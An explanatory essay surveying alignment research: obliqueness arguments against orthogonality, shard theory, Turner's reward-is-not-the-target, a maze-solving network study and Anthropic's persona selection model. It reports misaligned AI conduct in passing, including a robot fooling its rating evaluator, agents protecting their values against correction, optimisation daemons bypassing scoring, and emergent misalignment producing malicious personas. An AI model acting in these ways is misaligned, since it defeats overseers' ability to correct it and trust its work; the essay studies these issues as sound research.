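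She applies the same point to the thought experiment in which aliens pay people to make paperclips. Simply wanting paperclips would be awkward to imagine, so Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine an odd belief about aliens instead. He thus replaces a value with a belief in his own argument. People who became more intelligent would also revise their beliefs about what the aliens count as a paperclip.

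Taylor regards this as one of her weaker arguments. An observer who has more than a record of the robots' choices can often tell them apart. If the owner is at home on 500 of the next 1,000 days, a robot that learns probabilities from frequencies will abandon its estimate of 2/3 and start choosing differently. The robots also have different preferences about things they can't control. Given one clean room, the first would rather the owner were at home than away, while the second is indifferent.

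Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* describes a more thorough exchange, which preserves an agent's preferences between all events, including those it can't bring about. He draws each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal length is the event's probability, and its height is the probability multiplied by the expected value, so its slope is the expected value. Turning all the arrows by the same angle changes their slopes but keeps the slopes in the same order.

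In his example, a traveller can take a left or right path and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table gives the numbers before and after a turn of 30 degrees, with the probabilities rescaled to add to 1.

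| Path and world | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The left path has a higher expected value than the right path both before the turn (0.25 against −0.25) and after it (0.97 against 0.29), so the traveller goes left either way. But after the turn her beliefs look strange, because taking the left path has become evidence that she is in Right World. Demski admits that he has no good intuitive account of what such an agent is thinking.

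The freedom is limited because probabilities can't be negative, which rules out many turns. If some events are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad, only one direction can represent probability. Other theories rule out the exchange from the start. In *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts Leonard Savage, who attached probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, with Richard Jeffrey, who attached both to the same possible worlds. Demski works in Jeffrey's framework and thinks it is cheating to exclude the exchange by adopting axioms like Savage's.

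The argument shows that preferences alone can't reveal the split between probabilities and values, but it doesn't prove that an agent lacks separate values. A program that stores a table of probabilities and a table of points keeps the two separate, even if many other pairs of tables would produce the same behaviour. Demski also concludes that an agent can estimate how good each event would be without having a utility function anywhere, which bears more directly on trained systems. Taylor suggests that the parts of the human brain that seem to hold values may work like deep Q-learning, in which a network learns a single number for each action in each situation, and that number already combines predictions about outcomes with how good those outcomes are.

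### When the picture of the world changes

An agent's *ontology* is its account of what exists. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its utility function over the states in an ontology they understand. If the agent later adopts a better ontology, its utility function does not apply to the new states until the agent translates it.

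The cleaning robot could face a small crisis of this kind. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 3 points and a clean bedroom 2, and better sensors then show that what the robot had called the kitchen is two rooms, a kitchen and a pantry. The robot could give all 3 points to the room with the stove, split them equally between the two rooms, or award them only when both are clean. If it has only enough charge to clean one room, it goes to the kitchen under the first translation and to the bedroom under the other two. Its designers never chose a translation because they didn't know one would be needed.

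De Blanc considers defining the utility function over the agent's sensory inputs, since the set of possible input sequences doesn't change when the agent revises its theory of the world. But the programmers care about what happens outside the agent, and its inputs are only a proxy for that. A cleaning robot whose utility depended only on its camera images could get the maximum score by taping a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens.

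In the easy case, a new ontology agrees with the old one and only adds detail, so every old statement has a clear counterpart. Taylor thinks real advances in physics have not worked this way. Moving from Newton's mechanics to relativity warps the old concepts, and she expects any translation of old values to warp them too. An agent could choose the translation that minimises some measure of distortion, but she replies that choosing the measure looks more like a preference than a matter of rationality, so the agent would need values to decide how to keep its values.

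This is her strongest argument, because it explains how intelligence could shape values without depending on how anyone interprets behaviour. More intelligent agents have better ontologies, and an agent expresses its goals in the ontology it has, so its goals may change as it becomes more intelligent. Still, the change could be small. People learned that tables are mostly empty space and went on wanting tables. A critic in a later discussion asks readers to imagine trying, in good faith, to keep making diamonds while becoming ever more intelligent. They would face many puzzles about what counts as a diamond, but they would still use the universe very differently than if they had wanted something else.

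An agent also need not regard every change in its values as a loss. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend the framework that Jeffrey developed with Ethan Bolker to agents that refine their values, which standard theory holds fixed. Under the theorem on the value of information, a decision-maker can expect free information to help or at least do no harm, and London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for value refinement. The robot that refused a new table of points was defending values it already understood. If it had regarded its table as a rough draft, it would have had a reason to welcome some revisions.

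### Values that need a certain kind of mind

An animal that can't do mathematics won't value an elegant proof, and Taylor thinks an animal below a certain complexity is unlikely to have the values of a social species. She also expects a mind's values to depend on the machinery it already has. If a mind understands the world by finding analogies between mathematical structures, a goal stated in terms of those structures takes fewer extra instructions than a goal stated in other terms.

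In the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, one participant claims that some goals don't fit into a simple picture of the world, and that this alone refutes the orthogonality thesis. But the strong form of the thesis already makes an exception for difficulty that comes from the goal itself, and a goal that a simple mind can't represent arguably falls under that exception. The objection also applies only to simple minds, whereas the dispute over alignment concerns minds more complex than ours, which could presumably represent any goal that we can.

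Taylor's version of this view also applies to those minds. She thinks that an intelligent agent notices similarities between cases it had valued differently and adjusts its values to fit. For example, people who study risk often conclude that ordinary caution about bets implies an implausible utility function, and that people should be less cautious. Taylor finds it hard to describe this change as learning more about a utility function they had all along. But people sometimes keep the intuition and reject the principle instead, so reflection alone doesn't determine what they end up valuing.

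She also argues that preferences and intelligence are linked because exact expected-utility reasoning takes too much computation for a limited agent, while very intelligent agents are pushed towards it by the threat of money pumps. This relies on the disputed money-pump argument, and it concerns only the form of an agent's preferences. An agent can be an equally good expected-utility maximiser whether it maximises staples or paperclips.

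### Parts with ends of their own

Suppose a designer does separate values from understanding, so that one module scores possible futures by a simple rule and the others predict, plan and search. Adding computing power improves the planning modules but leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Taylor thinks the improved modules could develop drives of their own and bypass the scoring module, much as people use contraception despite drives that evolution gave them for reproduction. She and others call such a part an *optimisation daemon*. A search over a huge number of programs is especially prone to this problem, because it may find a program that is a better agent than the system running the search.

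Taylor's evidence is a history of failed designs, mostly theoretical. Researchers imagined a machine that only answered questions, then noticed that it could influence events to make its predictions come true. They also considered logical induction, but saw that one of the betting programs that set its probabilities might manipulate them to get itself built in the real world. Taylor concludes that any workable separation of values from understanding will look quite different from the simple one.

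One commenter replies that weak orthogonality still holds despite these arguments. For any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that function. The commenter is also confident that designers can build an immune system against daemons. With that protection, an agent would leave itself open to a takeover only knowingly, and only if it expected the result to serve something close to its existing values.

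The reply about weak orthogonality is sound, but it doesn't refute most of Taylor's view, because she cares more about which combinations of values and intelligence are likely. The reply about daemons is weaker. It assumes a defence that nobody has yet designed, and it applies better to an agent already intelligent enough to inspect itself than to a network still in training. But past failures can't show that every design will fail, and Taylor says that a theory of separation immune to daemons would be evidence against her view.

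### Human decisions as an example

People are the most intelligent agents available for study, and their values may not be separate from their understanding either. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, starts from a familiar picture in which people have a model of the world, a set of values, and a method for combining them into decisions. In this picture, rejecting good evidence because it comes from a political opponent is noise, but there are so many biases of this kind that the picture needs many corrections. Conjecture proposes instead that the beliefs, the values and the method are entangled from the start.

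Conjecture gives the example of a colleague who criticises someone's idea for a new tool, asking about the use case and whether building it is the best use of the inventor's time. The inventor struggles to take this in because the claims behind the idea are mixed with pride in having thought of it. The inventor can still separate out the claims and test them against the criticism. Conjecture thinks that people can do this for one question at a time, but that it always takes effort and the result may clash with their other motivations.

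The example suggests that a mind can partly create a separation between its beliefs and its values. It doesn't prove that the two are entangled, since a person with separate beliefs and values would behave the same way if the values sometimes interfered with the beliefs.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation assumed by the orthogonality thesis highly unrealistic. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect knowledge and values to be entangled in animals. But a language model learns to predict text without needing food or shelter, so the argument applies to it only if training ties knowledge to values in some similar way. Experiments that try to change one without the other are better evidence of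 whether training does this.

### Whether selection would remove arbitrary goals

In 2026 the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace started a debate with *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The essay accepts that an ingenious paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect an AI that reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with others to keep a narrow goal left over from training. An AI that wanted paperclips would have to keep that concept intact through every change in its ontology, whereas rivals that cared directly about becoming more capable would not. Following the philosopher Nick Land, lumpenspace expects the winners to value intelligence itself, which is a form of diagonality, but doesn't predict that they will be kind to people.

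An older essay, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, gives a simpler version of the argument, in which an AI that makes useless paperclips falls behind one that doesn't. If two AIs start with equal resources and reinvest at the same rate of return, but one uses 2% of its resources on paperclips every year, after 200 years it will have 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of its rival's resources. But a patient paperclip maximiser would make none until the competition was over. Lumpenspace concedes this, and so relies on the resources needed to translate the goal. Nobody in the debate measures that amount. If it stays roughly constant while the AI grows, it soon becomes a negligible share of the AI's resources.

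Critics also object that an AI may know its goal is an accident of training and pursue it anyway, as people do with values that evolution gave them. They add that thinking uses energy, so selection might favour simple, fast replicators over intelligent ones, and that an AI that defeated all its rivals early could escape the competition. Lumpenspace considers this last objection the strongest, but replies that such an AI would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. These tasks reward intelligence, but an AI can use intelligence for them without valuing it for its own sake.

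Several critics also complain that the essay argues against a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds someone could design. They are right about the thesis as Yudkowsky states it. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* had already accused people of moving from that claim to the much bolder one that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. The selection argument is a reasonable answer to the bolder claim, but it gives little support to the idea that goals converge on intelligence alone.

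### Whether existing human values can survive

In the comments on her thesis, Taylor says she thinks that aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is impossible. Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in people, had asked whether obliqueness changes much. He argued that alignment seems to matter as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those are values that people have or should have. He added that Yudkowsky saw similar complications early on and proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

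Taylor answers that people have less influence than this suggests, and that what they can influence doesn't have the same form as their present values. Those values therefore have to be translated, and the translation will differ from the original. In her view, extrapolated volition assumes that this translation is easy. She would rather people focus on modest increases in intelligence and on limiting how far their values drift with each one.

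Most of Taylor's arguments are too weak to support the word "impossible". Values are harder to infer from choices because the same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and values, but a developer can look at more than choices. The need for a complex mind is no obstacle to a superintelligence. Daemons are a serious engineering problem, but someone might solve it. Her conclusion therefore depends on two other claims, that people have no values definite enough to hand over and that no translation into a much better ontology would preserve the values they have. Conjecture's example makes the first claim plausible for some values, though a person can be confused about many things and still clearly not want to be tortured. For the second, Taylor cites the lack of a satisfactory solution and her own failure to find one after looking for some time.

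Dai considers that very weak evidence. He suggests that there might be a general method by which an agent can move from any ontology to any other, and he doesn't know how to rule it out. Because he is uncertain about this and much else, he wants to keep options open, either by having some trustworthy group secure control over the future or by pausing AI development. Taylor replies that attempts to control the whole future have mostly gone badly, and that a small chance of being wrong shouldn't determine what she works on. Dai's argument is stronger on the narrower point, because a problem that hasn't been solved may still be soluble. But an aligned superintelligence would need the method he hopes for. Until someone finds it, a developer who sets a system's values correctly today can't be sure they will mean the same thing once the system understands the world better than its developers do.

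## The view that many context-dependent values are enough

If a system's values keep shifting as it learns, as Taylor expects, it matters whether the system could be safe without one fixed objective. In *Shard Theory*, a series of essays, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) think that minds produced by learning, including human minds, have many contextual values, or *shards*, each active only in some situations, rather than one fixed objective. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Quintin Pope, describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. According to *Shard Theory: An Overview*, the theory aims to explain how a history of reinforcement leads to particular values. A developer who accepted the theory would try to develop good values through training instead of looking for a perfect objective to install.

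### How reinforcement builds a value

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Alex Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as the example in its summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A person tells a joke, and a friend's smile activates the person's reward circuitry. The brain then identifies the thoughts that led to the reward, a step called *credit assignment*, and makes such thoughts more likely in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard.

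A simple calculation shows how reinforcement can do something similar in a machine. Suppose a cleaning robot has one adjustable number *w* for each room. When it sees rubbish in a room, it picks it up with probability

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

Under REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, picking up the rubbish and earning a reward *R* changes that room's number by

$$\Delta w = \alpha R\,(1-\sigma(w)),$$

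where α sets the speed of learning. Let *w* start at 0 in every room, and let α and *R* both be 1. The robot first picks up kitchen rubbish half the time. After one reward in the kitchen the probability is 62%, and after two it is 71%. The bedroom's number hasn't changed. In a real network the rooms would share most of their weights, so the habit would spread to places that the network processes in a similar way, and nobody would have chosen how far.

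Several influences can act on one choice. Suppose longer training leaves the robot with an influence of +2 on picking up pans in the kitchen and one of −3 on making noise while someone is asleep. By day it picks up the pans with probability σ(2), or 88%. At night both influences apply, and the probability falls to σ(−1), or 27%. One could still call this a single objective with two terms, though each added influence makes that description less useful.

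### Reward as a training signal

The reward in this calculation is only a number that sets the size of a change, and nothing in the trained robot refers to it. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds on this point. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He doubts that training normally produces one, although many people expect a very capable agent trained on reward to make reward its goal.

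Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is responding to rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens those responses. Later the robot learns what the button does. Its training hasn't given it a tendency to seek changes to its own network, and it can foresee that if it kept pressing the button, it would come to care about pressing and neglect the rubbish. It leaves the button alone because that result is bad by its present values. Turner is using Omohundro's argument about goal protection to reassure. This is only partly reassuring because, as Pope adds, the robot would probably still want to control the button to stop anyone from giving it values it didn't endorse.

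Turner answers two arguments against his view. The first is that, according to some theorems, certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. But these theorems require the agent to explore far more than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in view, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things.

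Turner has since narrowed his claims. He first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but this isn't true in general of the algorithms he had in mind. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A 2023 note also limits the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. An agent that does plan can search for whatever it predicts will score highest, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. One contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that smart reinforcement-learning agents will therefore optimise for reward, and that Turner's essay has confused the debate by making strong claims about current AI that don't apply to the systems people worry about.

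Language models are a harder case, and Turner says he hasn't analysed what pre-training changes. Before reinforcement learning begins, a network trained on text about graders and test suites can already represent the idea of satisfying a grader. If it acts on that idea and earns reward, training will strengthen the idea. Turner's account allows for this, since he accepts that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes a little more like a person who cares about reward for its own sake. So his argument shows that reward need not become a goal, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

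### Human beings as the encouraging case

People are the best evidence that a mind without a single objective can be dependably kind. A father may be patient with his children but rude to other drivers, and give generously one month but forget the next. He may still look after his children for twenty years, through changes of job, religion and mood, without needing a complete theory of their welfare. An essay in a collection by Pope and colleagues describes people as an untapped source of evidence about alignment.

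One reply is that evolution prepared human brains for living in groups, while an AI has no such preparation. Turner has argued that the genome can't specify complex values directly, because a brain has to learn its own concepts. On this view, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, and people learn their complex values. Critics point to twin studies, which find that some of the variation in people's biases is heritable. That evidence fits either view, since genes that alter reward circuits would also alter what a person learns to value. Even if Turner is right, someone still has to find the rewards that would lead an AI, which is a very different kind of learner, to be kind.

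It is also uncertain how well shard theory describes people. ErisApprentice (2024) argues in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning and similar kinds of learning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain that may make value learning less local. De Font Reaulx proposes that biological reward signals are evidence about a single underlying quantity of value, which the mind represents and optimises for. The friend's smile would then be evidence that friendship is worth having. If this is right, much of the apparent disunity of human values would come from inconsistent estimates of that one quantity, and people would be a poor example of a mind with many separate values.

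Another objection is that people may be kind partly because they live among others who can punish them. Animals can't punish people, and people treat most animals much worse than they treat each other. A commenter who pressed this point later withdrew much of it, because developers can reward good behaviour directly and adjust an AI's network, which no society can do to its members. Developers have this advantage only while they control the training and can tell good behaviour from bad. The human case makes it plausible that a disunited mind can be good, but it gives much less reason to expect that a disunited AI will stay good once it is more powerful than everyone around it.

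### One plan, chosen in two ways

Turner's most distinctive claim is that an agent can be aligned even if some influences on its decisions are imperfect, as long as it isn't searching for the plan an evaluator would score highest. Suppose an owner asks a robot to clean the kitchen before guests arrive.

The first robot has an evaluator that predicts how highly the owner would rate each plan. The evaluator gives 7 to mopping the floor, 8 to mopping it and washing the dishes, and 9 to laying a rug over the stains and spraying lemon scent. The robot searches for the plan with the highest score, so it lays the rug and sprays the scent. It may know that the floor is dirty, but its objective is the predicted rating, and the floor matters only insofar as it affects that rating. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* makes the same point about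 diamonds. An agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce doesn't care about diamonds, and it has an incentive to find plans that the person would overrate.

The second robot has a shard that training strengthened when floors became clean. When it sees the stains, it thinks of the mop and bucket. If it thinks of covering the stains with the rug, it predicts a dirty floor underneath, and the shard counts against the plan. This robot also has faults. It leaves the grease behind the fridge because nobody moved the fridge during its training. But the harm is limited to some leftover grease, because the robot isn't looking for ways to exploit its own mistakes.

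The difference depends partly on how many plans the robot considers. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the robot's method of judging them greatly overrates ten. If the robot searches all million for the highest score, it will find one of those ten. If it considers only 20 plans drawn at random, the chance that they include any of the ten is about 1 in 5,000. If it considers 100,000, the chance is about 65%.

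Critics respond to this last case that a very capable agent must select strongly among plans, however it works internally, so one still needs a reason to think that the selection favours good outcomes. They also suspect that Turner is really objecting to simple evaluators, since one that compared a plan with a billion graded patterns could still work despite errors in a few of them. Turner can answer that the second robot has a reason to search carefully, because a plan that fools it leaves the floor dirty, whereas the first robot succeeds by fooling its evaluator. This difference is real, but it gives no protection if training has produced the wrong value. A robot that cares about shiny floors will varnish over the dirt, and it will stop the owner from interfering with its shiny floors as competently as another robot would protect clean ones.

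### Two goals in a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for contextual goals inside a network that another group had trained by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small colour picture of each maze as input. It started in the bottom-left corner and received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. In training, heading for the cheese therefore brought nearly the same results as heading for the top-right corner.

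In the test, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the region it occupied in training and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In many of the others, it went towards the corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal.

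A statistical model predicted the network's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. The model used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The network was less likely to go for distant cheese.

This is compatible with one objective that values both places and favors shorter walks. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain this way, because cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away, and an efficient planner would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates cheese-seeking. The evidence for this is thin, since the model is still right in 81.7% of mazes without the straight-line distance from the fork. In 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different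 sizes, the effect was also absent in three and reversed in one.

Mini and colleagues then inspected the network's intermediate results about halfway through, which form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers. They found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the contents of these channels with contents recorded in other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place. A check across all squares of 30 mazes gave weaker results. Swaps from random mazes shifted the move probabilities by 1.26% on average, and swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place still shifted them by 0.88%. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels shifted them by only 0.60%, so the 11 cheese-tracking channels probably carry some information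 besides the position of the cheese.

Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a chosen part of the maze, past the real cheese. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner. On 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average probability per step of following the path to the target was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At those rates, the chance of going straight to a target ten steps away would be 1.3% or 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also have other ways of finding cheese.

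They also recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese, and subtracted that difference while the network ran. In 100 mazes this substantially reduced moves towards the cheese at the fork, though adding the difference had no effect. When they made a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The two effective edits could be combined.

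The study supports shard theory in one important respect, since training on a single reward left a network with two goals that researchers could influence separately. The mix of goals also depended on the training, as networks trained with cheese only in the top-right one or two rows and columns never went for it outside the top-right region. But subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the researchers may have changed the network's estimate of where the cheese was rather than its attraction to cheese. And a small network with two goals can't show how hundreds of values would interact in a system that can think about itself. One sympathetic critic calls shard theory mostly a frame that hasn't discovered anything yet, and others ask how to tell which neurons belong to a shard, a question the maze study partly answers for one goal in one network.

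### The case against strong coherence

Some writers go further and argue that a single fixed objective would be unnatural in a learned system. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, defines strong coherence as having unchangeable final goals, or more exactly, choosing whatever maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. No known animal fits this description. Fear, play, friendship and love helped mammals to reproduce, yet mammals seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod concludes that learning produces systems that repeat whatever kinds of thinking worked in the past, but calls the argument low-confidence speculation.

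DragonGod also doubts that such a system would turn itself into a maximiser, and asks readers whether they would take a pill that made them maximise one simple utility function. Presumably few would. A critic asks whether they would take a pill that made them slightly more coherent. Many people might, and an agent that kept taking it could end up much more coherent. Another objection is that agents with changeable values might build a maximiser even if they never became one. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser by hand and that search processes don't produce them. That fairly describes current methods, but it is weak protection against future designers, who may include AI systems.

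*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats inconsistency as an advantage. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. Other concerns can outweigh fear during an approach until a twig cracks and fear triggers an escape. Competing values also limit each other, so no single criterion pushes behaviour to an extreme. The paper adds that a pure maximiser would have to examine impossibly many futures, citing chess, which has about 30⁶⁰ possible games.

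The chess example supports the opposite conclusion, since chess programs pursue a single goal very well without examining all those games. The cracking twig example doesn't require several values either, because an animal whose only goal was to survive would also run away once it had evidence of a predator. The argument about restraint is better, and it applies whenever at least one active value counts against an extreme plan. But an AI could have a thousand values that hold each other in check without any of them protecting people.

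### How many of the values have to be right

Critics of shard theory reply that having many values may create more ways for alignment to fail. If only one value concerns people, people may get a small share of the future. That value might also have to be right in detail to avoid a dystopia, and if several values concern people, each of them might have to be right.

Suppose an agent has five values that bear on how it treats people, and each independently has an 80% chance of being acceptable. The chance of a good result is 99.97% (1 − 0.2⁵) if one good value is enough, but about 33% (0.8⁵) if all five must be good. Turner leans towards the view that some good values are enough. He thinks that aligning part of an agent's motivation is much easier than aligning all of it, and that the more values influence an agent's decisions, the more likely it is that some of them are good. He rejects the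 demand that values withstand a search for their worst errors. But he finds it plausible that outcomes depend sensitively on how the good values influence decisions, and accepts that getting this right might be very hard.

A value that can veto a plan may protect people even if the AI's other values are bad. But a value that only controls a share of the AI's resources cannot stop the other values from using the rest to harm people. Shard theory doesn't yet predict which of these arrangements training will produce.

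### What the agent does to itself

An agent with many values still has to settle conflicts between them, and it might do so by adopting a single objective. One commenter says that if they could edit their own mind, they would keep a handful of aims, such as having a positive impact and perhaps gaining a lot of money or power, and remove their desires for good food and revenge. This worries the commenter because the aims they would keep are the ones that feel most like maximising something.

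Defenders expect a milder outcome, in which an agent that loves both dogs and diamonds may use a utility function to avoid wasting resources as it pursues both, without adopting that function everywhere. According to one reply to DragonGod, agents will remove the conflicts they notice but stop short of becoming maximisers, since that would go against preferences they already have. Turner thinks self-editing can also repair faults. He imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the impulse.

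The example works because the man makes his plans elsewhere, while his kindness is active. If he made them in the holiday home, the abusive impulse would guide his planning, and he might decide to stay. An AI whose training rewarded kindness mainly in conversation could have a similar problem, because its kindness might be inactive while it works on a technical task such as designing its own successor. Developers would therefore need to know which values are active when a system plans changes to itself, and they could learn little about this from its good behaviour in ordinary conversation.

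## The view that the thing to align is a character

A network full of competing influences could still behave dependably if training taught it to play one dependable character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think that AI assistants work roughly like this. In their account, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who asks Claude a question is mainly dealing with the Assistant, which is something like a character in a story the model is writing.

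If this view is right, the weights don't need a unified objective. A novelist can write a miser and a saint into the same chapter, and readers predict what the saint will do next from the saint's character rather than the novelist's. Developers would need to give the Assistant good, stable values and make sure the model keeps playing that character.

### From simulated authors to an Assistant

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the idea is original. In 2022 Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus both argued that a model that predicts text well has to represent the agents who produce the text. Janus called such models simulators, to distinguish them from the characters they simulate. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot's behaviour as role play. In 2025 nostalgebraist, who had also questioned whether a capable AI needs a fixed goal, pointed out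 that developers had at first only sketched the character they asked their models to play.

To predict the next sentence of a story well, a model has to keep track of what the characters want and know. In one story that the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to complete, for example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The same ability lets a model act as a crude assistant before any post-training, if it is given the start of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and writes the Assistant's lines. Under the persona selection model, post-training changes which character the network simulates in those lines, but the network still simulates a character.

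Training examples act as evidence about who that character is. One can write the idea as Bayes' rule, where *c* is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, *x* is a prompt and *y* is the answer that training reinforces:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a user asks for an ordinary program and the training example answers with code that contains a security hole. With invented numbers, one such example would have this effect:

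| Character of the Assistant | Probability before | Chance of writing the flaw unasked | Probability after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 0.1% | 19% |
| Careless | 9% | 2% | 38% |
| Malicious | 1% | 20% | 43% |

Marks and colleagues use this view to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated matters. They ask what sort of character would give the answer in the training example, and predict that the Assistant will become more like that character. They cite another case that fits this pattern, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and put the number of American states at 38.

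One commenter objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from people who don't know any better, so if models trained on it had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that the Assistant had merely become a poor programmer. One of the post's authors replies that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that the theory requires only a rise in malice compared with the original model. The reply is mathematically correct, because the malicious share rises whenever a malicious character is more likely than average to write the flaw, however rare malicious characters are. But nobody has measured the probabilities in the third column, and the commenter is right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than explanations made afterwards.

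The rule also can't be exactly right. A second example like the first would raise the malicious share to about 92%, and thousands would raise it to almost 100%, yet broadly malicious answers are fairly rare even in the affected models. Marks and colleagues themselves think that treating training as only updating on evidence goes somewhat too far.

### Asking openly for the bad behaviour

If the user in the example had asked for flawed code to show a class, all three characters would have been about equally likely to write it, and the probabilities would have stayed at 90%, 9% and 1%. Developers use this idea in *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when the model goes into use. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, compares a child learning to bully with one learning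 to play a bully in the school play.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested its method on harmless habits. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained normally picked up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

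They then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment. One set contained insecure code, another contained cheating on tasks, and the third contained only peculiar tastes in art and music. In all three, the instruction greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, while the model still learned the narrow habit. For the insecure code, they also tried a placebo that resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the code's flaws. It had no such effect, so the meaning of the added words matters.

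Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model's behaviour everywhere. Their explanation applies to writing in capital letters as well as to malice, and it doesn't need the idea of a character. The persona selection model predicts more specifically which other behaviours will change when the instruction is missing.

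The suppressed behaviour can come back, though. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Telling the model it was a truth-seeking AI brought back some of the broad misbehaviour. The same words had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

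In another experiment, the training data contained 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography and about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses when the question used the distinctive format of those 90. Inoculating with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this almost to zero in most training runs, but when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. With the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the model also called itself Hitler at substantial rates. The results varied a great deal between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation worked much better, so these figures are better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does.

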